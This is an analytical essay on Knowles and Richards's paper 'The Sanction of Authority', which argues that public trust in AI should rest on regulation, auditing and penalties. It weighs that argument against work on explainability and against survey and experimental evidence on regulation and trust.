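# The Sanction of Authority: grounding public trust in AI in regulation

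## Trust through understanding, and why it may not suit the public

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Bran Knowles and John T. Richards argue that the public will trust AI only when a visible system of rules, expert auditors and penalties governs the organisations that build and use it. Knowles lectures in data science at Lancaster University, and Richards is a researcher at IBM. They presented the paper in March 2021 at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. "Sanction" can mean an authority's approval or a penalty it imposes. Their argument requires both, with auditors approving the systems that deserve it and regulators punishing the organisations behind those that don't.

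Knowles and Richards dispute a common assumption in computer science that people distrust AI because they do not understand it. If that were right, the natural remedy would be explainable AI, methods that describe how a model works or why it gave a particular output. A bank might use such a method to tell a rejected applicant which entries on the form counted most against them. Knowles and Richards think these methods can help experts inspect a system but do not directly build public trust, and may even reduce it.

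Trust here means willingness to be vulnerable to a person, system or institution because one expects it to behave well. Trustworthiness means the qualities that make something deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. One can exist without the other, since patients can refuse an accurate diagnostic tool and savers can hand their money to a fraud. Institutional trust is trust that a system of rules and enforcement works, rather than trust in a particular person, product or company. Richards gives food, aviation and pharmaceuticals as examples in Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*. Few passengers could judge whether an aircraft is airworthy, but they board because they believe that somebody competent checks aircraft and punishes airlines that neglect safety.

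### A model built for colleagues

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper, gives the most influential account of how one party comes to trust another. It defines trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts, called the trustor, is willing because they think the other side will do something that matters to them, even if they have no means of watching or controlling what it does. The paper distinguishes this willingness from actually taking a risk, which comes later, and from cooperation, which can occur without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, so the employee runs little risk and needs little trust.

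On this account, people judge whether someone deserves trust by looking for three qualities:

- **Ability** is competence in a particular domain. A good surgeon may be a hopeless accountant.
- **Benevolence** is goodwill towards the trustor, beyond the other party's own interest.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the trustor accepts.

Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, applied the model to AI. They drew a fourth quality, predictability, from later organisational research, along with three stages of trust: a person forms a belief about the other party, decides to accept vulnerability, and acts on the decision. They also added conditions that affect trust in a technology. Some concern the person, such as appetite for risk and past experience. Others concern the setting, including the task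 and the institutions around it, and others the technology itself: how well it performs, whether its purpose has clear limits, and whether its results can be explained.

From this they derived four kinds of technique that should support trust. Fairness techniques detect or reduce discrimination, for instance by correcting biased training data. Explainability techniques either use a model simple enough to understand or build a second model to help people interpret the original. Auditability techniques let outsiders challenge a system, often by recording which data shaped which output. Safety techniques protect the data and the model against tampering and theft.

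This approach ties trust to facts about the system, so a company cannot satisfy it with advertising alone, and it gives engineers definite work to do. It also fits how people come to trust a tool they use every day. A radiologist who reads scans with software can compare its suggestions with later biopsies, learn where it fails and rely on it accordingly. In one experiment, people trusted a model more and moved their own predictions towards its output after they had seen it perform accurately, while a stated accuracy figure alone generally had little effect. Good information should also protect against excessive trust, which in a hospital can do as much damage as too little.

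That experiment appears in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), a review by Knowles, Richards and Frens Kroeger, a trust researcher at Coventry University. The review also reports some discouraging results for explanation, even among people who operate the systems. Non-expert users rarely trusted the explanations they received, and explanations did not greatly improve experts' decisions. So the case for assessment by users is stronger where they can see a system's track record than where they must rely on a description of how it works.

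### Users, subjects and controllers

The radiologist uses the system directly, but her patient does not. Knowles and Richards put most of the public in the patient's position: "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI."

Knowles and colleagues later turned this remark into a classification. A user knowingly operates an AI system to get something done. A subject is affected by a system, often without choosing or noticing it. A controller develops, buys, monitors or regulates the system and so helps shape it; in the hospital, controllers would include the managers who bought the software. The review drew on 78 texts about trust in AI, which focused mainly on users, and on 57 papers from the FAccT conference, which gave subjects more attention. Even there, the categories often blurred. Of 23 papers on fairness, 10 treated the technology itself as the thing to be trusted.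 Knowles and her co-authors doubt that it makes sense to speak of subjects trusting a technology they have no way to assess.

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards make the point by following a member of the public through the stages of belief, decision and action.

A person needs expertise to judge a system's ability and integrity, and repeated encounters with it to judge its predictability. Toreini and colleagues describe a pipeline that runs from data collection through training and testing to use, and choices at any stage can affect whether the resulting system deserves trust. A member of the public would have to follow that pipeline for every system that affects them. Often they do not know a system is there, so they cannot revise their opinion of it as they would of a colleague.

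Knowles and Richards also find it odd to credit a machine with benevolence. Toreini and colleagues had a partial answer to this. When a model is opaque, they wrote, people can judge benevolence and integrity indirectly, through the organisation behind it. But they conceded that such trust is hard to justify after scandals over the misuse of personal data. Another of their examples supports the objection. Cleaner training data can reduce bias, they wrote, but this raises trust only once people can see the improvement, and they may well see it only through news articles or long-term statistics. The public is then relying on a journalist or a statistician rather than on its own assessment of the system.

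Trust as a **decision** means accepting a risk. Someone who relies on a colleague to finish a task takes a bounded risk and bears the consequences if it goes wrong. Judging whether AI is good for society is different. A shopper may have nothing to fear personally from facial recognition in the high street and still object to living under it, or worry that it will misidentify other people. Knowles and Richards conclude that "risk" is too simple a notion for such judgements. This seems right, but it applies to fewer cases than the point about belief. A benefits claimant whose payments depend on an algorithm faces an ordinary personal risk, and could weigh it as one if they knew enough.

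In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the trustor could have chosen not to act. But a loan applicant can avoid the lender's scoring system only by giving up the loan, and the next lender may use a similar system. Toreini and colleagues acknowledge that people may use a service they do not fully trust because they see no alternative, which the sociologist Brian Wynne called "as if" trust. Knowles and Richards reply that if people act the same way whatever they believe, the model does not explain why the belief matters.

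Many researchers value trust because they expect distrustful people to avoid AI, and on that view distrust should push companies to improve. If the public cannot avoid AI, its distrust puts little economic pressure on companies. Knowles and Richards overstate this slightly when they treat refusal as meaningless, since people can sometimes withhold their data. People can also vote and go to court, and Knowles and Richards themselves expect lawsuits to help establish norms for AI. Their argument mostly rules out discipline by the market, which leaves public institutions to discipline companies.

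### How much of this counts against Toreini and colleagues

Knowles and Richards warn against applying Toreini and colleagues' model of trust to the public, though a footnote acknowledges that Toreini and colleagues never claimed it applied there. They object that the earlier paper does not specify who is doing the trusting, which invites readers to apply the model to everyone. The earlier paper's abstract gives them some grounds, since it refers to systems that "users and the public can justifiably trust", and the version published in 2020 has "users and the larger public". But that wording describes an aim and does not claim that the public forms trust in the same way as users.

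The two papers also have more in common than the contrast between them suggests. Toreini and colleagues reported that attempts to repair trust in science by teaching the public more science are now widely discredited, because people weigh scientific claims against their own values and experience. One of their four kinds of technique is meant to let auditors, regulators and other third parties supervise a system.

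A more important limit of the older model is that Mayer and colleagues meant it for trust between two specific parties. They wrote that their definition applies to an identifiable party whom the trustor sees as acting with volition. They deliberately set aside work that treats trust as a social phenomenon, naming a 1985 article by the sociologists J. David Lewis and Andrew Weigert. Knowles and Richards take their idea of "system trust" from that article. The 1995 model can therefore be sound for trust between colleagues and still explain little about citizens' trust.

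Some theorists would deny that confidence in a well-policed system is trust at all. The organisational researchers whom Toreini and colleagues drew on use the term "deterrence-based trust" for reliance that rests on regulation limiting what the other party can do, and they class it as a form of distrust. Mayer and colleagues likewise thought that the threat of punishment could produce cooperation without trust. Knowles and Richards can answer that people are still vulnerable, but to failures of enforcement. A passenger who relies on aviation rules may need no faith in the airline's goodwill, but is exposed if the inspectors are lazy or corrupt. On this reading, people can trust the system of enforcement while remaining suspicious of every company under it.

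### Are the public still subjects?

In 2021 Knowles and Richards asked what member of the public was consciously "adopting" AI. Many people now use it knowingly. OpenAI reports in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that ChatGPT, its chatbot, has more than 1 billion weekly users. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese news site DoNews, relaying Bloomberg, reported a newer OpenAI figure of more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying. In Britain, DSIT, the government's science and technology department, found in its 2025/2026 public engagement survey that 56 per cent of adults used AI that produces human-like text or speech.

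These people are users in the full sense. They know they are dealing with AI, they can check its answers against what they already know, and many could easily switch to a competitor. The action-stage objection is therefore much weaker for chatbots, as is the claim that distrust cannot hurt a company. The belief-stage objection has weakened less, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can notice a silly answer but cannot see what the company tested before release or what it does with the conversation. The usage figures also don't show that users trust the product, since people use things they are wary of, especially at work.

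The situation with other kinds of AI looks much as it did in 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a report on a survey of British attitudes, lists facial recognition in policing and systems that assess welfare eligibility, loan repayment and cancer risk as already in use. According to NatCen, a British social research organisation, only 18 per cent of UK adults had heard of AI being used in welfare assessments, and 24 per cent had heard of its use in decisions on loan eligibility. These figures cover all adults, so they do not show how many claimants or borrowers knew that AI had played a part in their own case, but they make it unlikely that most people are monitoring such systems. In earlier research for the UK government by the consultancy BritainThinks, participants struggled to name examples of AI in their daily lives, yet realised that advanced technology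 was at work behind the scenes. That is close to what Knowles and Richards mean when they say that the public can relate to AI only as an abstraction.

Policing shows why awareness may not solve the problem. NatCen found that 90 per cent of adults knew of facial recognition in policing, about as many as knew of driverless cars. But knowing about the cameras gives a passer-by no way to check their error rate and no practical way to decline the scan. Job applicants are in a similar position when an employer uses software to sort applications, even if the advertisement says so. An applicant may also use a chatbot to draft the application, and so be a user of one AI system and the subject of another.

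## Trust through rules, auditors and penalties

A job applicant cannot inspect the software that sorts applications, but may have some idea whether anyone else does and whether an employer who misuses it is penalized. Knowles and Richards think public trust in AI has to rest on this kind of knowledge.

### AI as an institution

"The Sanction of Authority" uses the term "AI-as-an-institution" for what the public trusts or distrusts, meaning the whole system of rules and enforcement that governs those who build and use AI. "Institution" is used as in "the institution of banking", which includes laws and supervisors as well as banks. People can trust this institution without trusting any AI company, as long as they believe that the rules push companies to build decent systems and use them responsibly.

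When companies release harmful systems, the institution has therefore failed too, because it should have stopped them. Companies also represent the institution to the public. Knowles and Richards count lawmakers, regulators and intergovernmental bodies among its representatives, but suggest that the organisations developing and using AI may be the most visible. A company's conduct can therefore damage trust in regulators who had no part in it.

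Knowles and Richards use the British sociologist Anthony Giddens's structuration theory to describe what such a system consists of. The theory holds that social structures shape what people do, and last only because people keep acting on them. For example, a restaurant inspector uses hygiene rules to decide what to look for, and maintains those rules by closing dirty kitchens. If inspectors stopped closing kitchens, the rules would still be law but would no longer affect how restaurants operate.

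The public can form a view of an institution of this kind even if nobody designed it. In 2021 Knowles and Richards thought the one for AI was badly underdeveloped and that people had noticed. They cite the congressional hearings on Facebook, where American legislators showed so little technical knowledge that viewers had reason to doubt Congress could write good laws or punish a company that misbehaved.

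### Meanings, norms and power

Giddens distinguished three dimensions of social structure, and each raises its own questions about AI.

**Signification** is shared meaning. A patient on a hospital ward assumes that someone in a white coat is a doctor, because everyone there reads the coat the same way. With AI, people need to know what counts as evidence that a system deserves trust, and how to recognise one that doesn't. A sign is useless if everyone interprets it differently. If a lender's website calls its model "fair", the word could refer to any of several statistical measures, and the model might do well on one and badly on another.

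**Legitimation** concerns norms and the penalties that back them. People want to know who chose the values that guide AI, whether those values resemble their own, and whether anyone has been visibly punished for breaking the rules. By 2021 companies, governments and campaign groups had published many statements of AI ethics. Knowles and Richards see these as attempts to claim values for the field, but complain that the statements rarely explain how to put those values into practice. Norms also lose force when people break them without being punished.

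**Domination** is Giddens's term for power over things and people. An AI regulator would have power over things if it could obtain a company's model and test data, and power over people if it could order the company to stop using the model. Domination raises the questions of which laws protect the public, whether anyone can enforce them, and who ultimately has authority over AI systems. Officials need enough power to act, but Knowles and Richards add that people trust a regulatory system more when it also restrains its officials and does not depend on their goodwill.

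The dimensions have to fit together. A code of ethics sets norms, but it has no power if nobody enforces it. An inspector with the power to shut down any system would also need norms, because companies could fairly call the decisions arbitrary if there were no agreed standard.

### Facework

Most people never deal with a regulator, so they judge the system by whoever represents it. In 1955 the sociologist Erving Goffman wrote about "face", the favourable image that people claim for themselves in company, and called what they do to live up to it "facework". Giddens borrowed "facework" in 1990 to help explain why people trust systems they cannot see, such as medicine. He thought this trust comes partly from the experts they meet at "access points", for instance a doctor in a consulting room. Kroeger (2017), in *Facework*, found that later writers often confused the two ideas, and supplied a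 formal definition.

Facework in Kroeger's sense is conduct by an institution's representatives that shows outsiders whether its rules and powers work. Friendliness alone does not qualify. When a pharmacist refuses to sell a drug without a prescription, the customer learns that the rule exists and that pharmacists follow it even when they lose a sale. The customer may then extend their trust in the pharmacist to the control of medicines generally. Representatives also send signals they do not intend, as when an inspector signs a form without reading it.

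Knowles and Richards adapted Kroeger's scheme to AI and gave examples for each dimension.

| Dimension | Positive facework | Negative facework |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Stressing that people control AI; pointing to documentation and outside audits of it | Grand promises about future AI; explaining a system's inner workings to the public |
| Legitimation | Celebrating good systems and the removal of bad ones; displaying a certificate and describing the checks behind it | Hiding untrustworthy systems; many companies each certifying themselves |
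| Signification | Saying what "trustworthy AI" means and relating it to public concerns | Giving purely technical reasons for trust; dwelling on inconsistent interpretations of fairness |

Publicising failures can help build trust. A regulator who announces the withdrawal of a harmful system admits that the system reached the public, but also shows that somebody noticed and acted. Knowles and Richards want officials to report AI's benefits as well, because constant bad news could convince people that AI is threatening by default.

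The paper derives these examples from theory and does not test them. Knowles and Richards also wanted representatives to explain that AI's "intelligence" is confined to very specific contexts. That advice is now dated, because it is hard to say this to people who use one chatbot for programming, legal drafting and medical questions. Their broader advice to be clear about what current systems can and cannot do still holds.

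### Documents written for auditors

An auditor needs something to examine. Knowles and Richards note that laws on consumer protection, product safety, discrimination and personal data already covered AI in principle, but authorities struggled to enforce them. A model may be too opaque for anyone to prove a violation, or it may disadvantage a group by using data that seem unrelated to it.

Knowles and Richards's remedy is AI documentation, a structured record of a system's data, tests, intended uses and limits. Some companies already kept such records, and Richards had helped develop a method for writing IBM's version, called FactSheets. Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could interpret these documents, which people sometimes compare to nutrition labels on food. They would write them for external auditors, experts who examine a system and are independent of the organisation that built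 or uses it. The public would then rely on the auditors' approval.

For regulation to work, engineers and lawyers need an agreed language that links technical facts to legal concepts. For example, a judge may have to use error rates from a lender's engineers to decide whether the lender discriminated. Knowles and Richards propose a standard set of statistics for qualities such as fairness, with notes on the context in which the organisation uses the system.

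"The Sanction of Authority" also calls for a body of precedents, similar to case law, made up of decisions on whether particular systems were trustworthy. The documentation for a new system could cite the closest earlier cases and describe how the system differs from them, which would help regulators treat similar systems alike. AI researchers could start with hypothetical systems until real decisions accumulated. The documents, the language and the precedents would then develop together. For example, if an auditor could not settle a case because the documents lacked a certain fact, later documents would include it.

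Knowles and Richards deliberately leave "trustworthy" undefined because they expect its meaning to emerge from this process. Much of the common law developed this way, but the approach is hard on the first companies to be audited, because they cannot know in advance exactly what standard they have to meet.

In a supplier's declaration of conformity, the maker of a component states that it performs as specified, much as a chip manufacturer does. A company that buys a model needs this information to use it properly, but the declaration doesn't replace an external audit, because the public is affected by the whole system in which the model is used. For example, a bank's staff may correct for a model's bias, or the bank may misuse an accurate model.

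Internal ethics boards consider questions closer to the public's concerns, such as who might be harmed. But they typically report to the company's chief risk officer, and outsiders have to take the company's word that it listened to the board. Knowles and Richards regard both practices as necessary because auditors will depend on the records and habits they create, but neither practice lets anyone outside the company overrule it.

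### An invented case

In an invented example, a lender uses a model to decide applications for personal loans. According to the lender's documentation, the model approved 300 of 500 applicants in group A, or 60 per cent, and 210 of 500 in group B, or 42 per cent. Regulators and lenders have already agreed to divide the lower rate by the higher one and to investigate any result below 0.80. Here the result is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. To reach 0.80, the model would have had to approve 240 applicants in group B, 30 more than it did.

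The agreed ratio belongs to signification, because it gives everyone the same way to read the approval figures. Without it, the lender could choose whichever measure made the model look best. The figure of 0.80 resembles a rule of thumb in American employment law. Vredenburgh (2022) writes in *The Right to Explanation* that, under this rule, a protected group's hiring rate should stay above 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. A lower rate counts as evidence of discrimination, and the employer has to justify its hiring practice.

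The external auditor likewise treats 0.70 as a reason to investigate, since the groups might differ in income or existing debt. Obtaining the model and the lender's records belongs to domination. Suppose she finds that the model lowers applicants' scores for moving house often, that people in group B move more often, and that frequent moves are a poor predictor of whether someone will repay. She concludes that the lender has disadvantaged group B without a good reason, and refuses to approve the model. Her decision applies a norm, so it belongs to legitimation.

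The regulator then uses its power over the lender, again a matter of domination, to suspend the model and order a review of the 290 refusals in group B. As facework, it publishes a notice explaining what the auditor found and what the lender must do, in words that a borrower can follow. The notice strengthens legitimation by showing that breaking the norm against discrimination has consequences, and it strengthens signification by showing readers what sort of evidence counts. The decision also becomes a precedent, so the next lender that wants to use frequent moves as a factor will have to show in its documentation why its case is different.

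Under such an audit, a lender with a ratio of 0.81 would escape investigation even if it used the same factor for the same bad reason. Knowles and colleagues later reported researchers' worry that audits based on such statistics may create unwarranted trust and discourage deeper questions about inequality. Auditing group averages also does little for an applicant refused because the lender recorded her income wrongly.

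### Does a refused applicant need an explanation?

Knowles and Richards see "no direct role" for explainable AI in promoting public trust, but they would bar any model from a decision if nobody could explain to the relevant experts how it reached its result. They object to explaining a system's inner workings to the public because they suspect this implies that people must understand AI to decide which systems to trust or to challenge what a model does, when the institution should do both. The idea is plausible, but they offer it as a proposal and cite no experiment in which explanations gave people this impression.

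In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) identify three things an explanation can do for a refused applicant: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show what she could change to get a different result. Their method looks for a small change in the applicant's details that would have changed the outcome if everything else had stayed the same, without explaining the model's internal logic. In their example, a lender tells someone that it refused the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have approved it at £45,000.

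If the applicant earns £46,000, she now knows which record to dispute. Without the explanation, she might have to check everything the lender holds about her, possibly tens of thousands of items. If the record is right, she knows roughly what would have to change. But a better-paid job could alter other details the model uses, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several such explanations, because the smallest change may be one the applicant cannot make. They also concede that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to detect bias. In the invented case, a refused applicant in group B could receive an accurate explanation and never learn of the 0.70 ratio.

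Vredenburgh takes the objection further and argues that evidence of the kind an audit produces may not be enough for the people affected. She describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal employment regulator. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what the score meant. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for it, because otherwise they can't tell whether they have grounds for complaint.

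Her argument rests on fairness, so it would hold even if explanations did nothing for trust. She thinks people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means influencing the rules, planning around them, and correcting mistakes. This interest is strongest in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. But she agrees with Knowles and Richards that nobody can do all this alone for every institution that affects them, and she would give people free expert help. When Indiana tried out automated welfare decisions, claimants received "failure to cooperate" notices and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document was missing.

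Knowles and Richards partly answer this. They insist that the public should be able to scrutinise and challenge AI, and they expect lawsuits by members of the public or their advocates to add to legal precedent. They also think good documentation would help more than a simplified account of a model, because it would record who judged the system good enough to use and why. But people sue only if they suspect that something went wrong. Knowles and Richards themselves observe that AI discrimination is hard to detect, which makes people less likely to go to court. Giving people reasons for decisions would therefore help produce the lawsuits that Knowles and Richards rely on.

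The disagreement is narrower than the sweeping statement about explainable AI in "The Sanction of Authority" suggests. The paper describes the field as including methods that explain why a system reached a particular decision, but its argument concerns only accounts of how systems work inside, which leaves room for a lender to give reasons. In the later review, Knowles and colleagues reported that subjects are thought to care less about how a system works than about why it made a particular decision, and that counterfactuals may be more useful for helping them act.

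The line between reasons and workings is not always clear, though. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work, who earned a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others. Campaigners publicised the method, and people used this account of how the system worked to correct mistakes in their own cases. The account also exposed a flaw that the responsible authorities should have caught, so it is hard to see how keeping the method secret would have served public trust.

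Harper and Weber (2023), in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, build on Knowles and Richards but ask for more openness. They imagine a loan system in which a bank employee interprets the model's prediction and tells the applicant the decision, the reasons for it and what data the bank used. The model can stay closed to the public while experts audit it. They fault the Los Angeles Police Department for using software to predict crime while hiding from residents how officers interpreted and acted on the predictions.

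Philosophers disagree about how much explanations can achieve. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can give people what they want from an explanation and would judge the systems by their outcomes, which favours audits. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. His point matters most when a government uses AI to make decisions about its citizens. An expert's approval can show citizens that the system met a standard, but it can't replace knowing why the state acted as it did.

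Knowles and Richards's position is most defensible if auditors examine the model's workings and the lender gives each refused applicant the reasons and a way to appeal. Their worry that explanations could erode public trust is also weaker in this case, because an explanation with a right of appeal doesn't suggest that applicants must police AI by themselves.

### Schneier on social trust

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in his talk *AI and Trust*, which he restated in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, based on what we know of someone's character, from social trust, the confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, but large societies also need laws and security technology.

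He thinks governments create this social trust and should do so for AI by regulating the organisations that build and control it, with penalties large enough to change their behaviour. He thinks markets won't create it because companies profit from surveillance and manipulation. He especially worries that people will mistake a friendly chatbot for a friend when it is a service run by a company with its own interests. This concern extends the case for regulation to people who use AI knowingly, whom Knowles and Richards largely set aside.

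Schneier calls for several measures that *The Sanction of Authority* does not. He wants laws requiring organisations to disclose when they use AI, how they train it and what biases it has. He also wants a legal duty for those who hold people's data to act in those people's interests, as doctors and lawyers must, and publicly built models as an alternative to corporate ones. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *How to build AI for democracy*, write that governments' efforts should "include but not stop with regulating the companies". Schneier also acknowledges a drawback of relying on rules. To work for millions of strangers, a system of social trust has to ignore much of their individual circumstances, and it can build prejudice into its procedures, a risk that also arises when an auditor applies one approval ratio to every lender.

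## Whether regulation produces trust, and whether that trust is deserved

Knowles and Richards predict that the public will come to trust AI once people can see rules, auditors and penalties at work. They base this on sociological theory and report no data. Other researchers have gathered relevant evidence, but little of it covers every step from a working regulator to public trust in AI. Even if regulation does produce trust, people may trust a regulator that fails to protect them.

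### Belief in safeguards

The most favourable evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. A University of Melbourne team ran it between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with some funding from the accounting firm KPMG. The team estimated how strongly each of four groups of attitudes predicts trust in AI, holding the others constant. Institutional factors were by far the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62, followed by expected benefits (0.23) and AI literacy (0.11). Worry about risks predicted slightly lower trust (−0.08).

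If people distrusted AI mainly because they didn't understand it, literacy should have mattered more than this. But the model doesn't directly test Knowles and Richards's claim. A survey taken at one moment can't show which attitude came first, and someone who already likes AI may assume that somebody competent supervises it. The two attitudes are even harder to separate because one of the four statements measuring belief in safeguards is that there are enough of them "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, and feeling comfortable with AI is very close to trusting it.

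The institutional factor also combines belief in laws and safeguards with confidence that universities, hospitals, governments and companies will use AI in the public interest. Knowles and Richards treat these separately, but the 0.62 doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the rules. Simple correlations suggest that the rules matter, since trust correlated at 0.67 with belief that regulation is adequate and at 0.54 with confidence in organisations.

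The literacy factor covered training, how well people felt they understood AI, and whether they thought they could use it effectively. Someone could score highly on all three without ever having an AI decision explained to them. The 0.11 is therefore weak evidence about explainable AI, though it does count against the idea that teaching people about AI is enough to win their trust.

### Laws that few people have heard of

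Knowles and Richards expect trust to come from rules that people can see working. Yet 83 per cent of respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, which might help explain why 54 per cent were wary of trusting AI. Low awareness doesn't explain why belief in safeguards varied so much between countries. In India 73 per cent thought them adequate, compared with 23 per cent in both New Zealand and Finland. Finland belongs to the European Union, which had already adopted its wide-ranging AI Act, while India had no comparable statute.

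Awareness of the law partly explains the pattern. A clear majority thought safeguards sufficient in only six countries (India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt), all of which were among the countries where awareness of AI laws was highest. But even in China, where awareness was highest of all, only 49 per cent knew of any such law, while 69 per cent thought the safeguards adequate, so many respondents there evidently thought they were protected without knowing of any AI law that protected them. Most people in China and India also had confidence in their government's use of AI, so belief in safeguards may partly reflect trust in the state. People with high incomes were also more likely to think regulation sufficient (69 per cent, compared with 28 per cent of people with low incomes). People with low incomes may have less experience of rules working in their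 favour.

New laws don't seem to have reassured people much yet. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the average rating of current laws did not change, and in Germany the share of people who found them adequate fell from 41 to 31 per cent. Knowles and Richards could reply that they called for visible enforcement, and that a law nobody has yet enforced doesn't fairly test their idea.

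The approval of outside experts is central to Knowles and Richards's proposal, but it was the least persuasive of eight options when Gillespie and colleagues asked people what would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party persuaded 74 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the right to keep one's data out of the system and 84 per cent for laws, regulations or policies governing responsible use. Seventy-four per cent is still a large majority, and respondents may have pictured a consultancy paid by the company rather than an inspector with legal powers.

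Public support for regulating AI does not show that regulation would produce trust. A December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), found strong support for regulating AI in every country. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, but trust in technology firms or in government made no significant difference. Many of these people want AI restrained because it worries them, and they may still worry after a law passes.

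### What happens when researchers change the regulation

Experiments are better at isolating causes, and one set comes close to testing the prediction, though it concerns financial technology. *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens’ trust in firms* (2023) reports two survey experiments with 1,195 people. An earlier version, *Varieties of Regulatory Regimes and their Effect on Public Trust*, explains that participants judged a hypothetical company under nine regulatory designs. They trusted it more when there was a state regulator, and less under self-regulation or deregulation. This supports Knowles and Richards's view that companies can't replace public authority by certifying themselves.

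A less comfortable finding from the experiments is that when participants trusted the regulator, their trust in the company rose even if the regulator relied on the company's pledges instead of strict oversight. A trusted regulator can apparently increase trust in companies that it barely checks. In terms of the two senses of "sanction", official approval raised trust without much threat of punishment.

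A regulator's reputation matters a great deal, and researchers have begun to ask what produces it. Maman (2022, *Do Regulators’ Democratic Qualities increase Willingness to Trust Companies?*) showed 1,984 people a fictitious app that needed full access to their financial data, and varied four democratic qualities of the agency regulating it. Only inclusiveness directly raised trust in the company. Giving the regulator all four qualities raised trust in the company indirectly, by increasing trust in the regulator. Knowles and Richards write mostly about regulators' expertise and powers, and much less about whom regulators include.

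*The Sanction of Authority* emphasises publicising penalties, which it regards as good facework. Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues (2024), in *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested a similar idea outside AI, with 5,765 people in six countries. Participants read about a vegetable grower that overused a toxic pesticide, a bank that missed money laundering, and a hospital that lost patients' data to hackers. Some then learned how the regulator responded, while a control group learned only what the regulator's job was.

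Across all the countries and cases, news of enforcement had no significant effect on trust in the regulator (p = 0.11). In Norway it even lowered trust in the data protection authority. Harsher enforcement helped slightly. A high fine raised trust by 0.14 points on a seven-point scale compared with a formal warning, and a strict reading of the rules raised it by 0.13 compared with a flexible one. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that any communication about enforcement increased trust, so the evidence is mixed. Reading one paragraph about one fine is also far less exposure to regulation than Knowles and Richards have in mind. People trust aviation after decades of crash investigations that led to changes, and no survey experiment can reproduce that. But regulators should not expect a few well-publicised fines to raise public trust much.

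*Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, describes two survey experiments in Belgium. All participants read about government projects that used AI to spot damaged roads, predict tax fraud and follow crowds at events through their mobile phones, and were told that independent experts had raised questions about privacy. Some participants then read about safeguards. In the first experiment, these included independent lawyers supervising the projects and a promise that decisions would always be explainable. In the second, they included human review of every decision and checks for discrimination.

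None of the safeguards reliably made much difference to trust. Existing attitudes, such as concern about privacy, predicted it far better. One participant recalled losing benefits because a computer had switched a date between two family members' records. Interviews produced similar findings. Officials hoped to earn trust by improving each project, but campaign groups judged projects by their general idea of how governments use AI, which they based largely on past scandals.

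The interviews offer some support for Knowles and Richards' view that people respond to AI as an institution and don't assess one system at a time. The experiments offer less support, because they suggest that announcing safeguards changes few minds. However, those safeguards were promises the government made about its own conduct, and no outside body could punish it for breaking them. Kleizen and colleagues suggest that such measures may be more useful for preventing future scandals than for winning quick approval.

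*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) studied private firms and appears at first to contradict Knowles and Richards. Participants rated descriptions of companies that varied in five features, each at three levels. Transparency and benevolence (considering the technology's benefits for society and listening to customers) mattered most. Adherence to national or international standards also helped, while data quality and reliability mattered less.

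Prissé and colleagues left government regulation and certification out of the descriptions, so their experiment can't show that transparency works better than either. They also used "transparency" in an unusual sense, choosing it over explainability because they thought laypeople would care "whether a societal authority understands and validates the technology". That is almost exactly Knowles and Richards's position, yet Prissé and colleagues conclude that companies gain trust by explaining their technology clearly. At the least, their results don't support the suspicion that public explanations erode trust.

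Overall, the experiments favour a modest version of the prediction. A state regulator's presence can raise trust in a company, especially if people already trust the regulator, but messages about safeguards and penalties do little in the short run. Tamò‐Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating for trust*, reach a compatible view from research on trust in automation. They identify 16 factors that affect such trust and argue that law influences some more than others. Rules about which tasks AI may perform are more likely to affect trust than measures to make people aware of their tendency to defer to machines. Unlike a warning about over-reliance, a ban on using AI for some purpose works even if people don't change their habits.

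### Reasons to distrust an approved system

Trust that follows from regulation can also be misplaced. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more after learning that a human was involved in its decisions. But human overseers often do the job badly. Some accept whatever the machine recommends, others ignore good advice, and people are generally poor at judging the accuracy of an algorithm's predictions. A company could therefore gain trust by appointing a reviewer who never overrules anything, because the public would have no way of knowing that the safeguard was useless.

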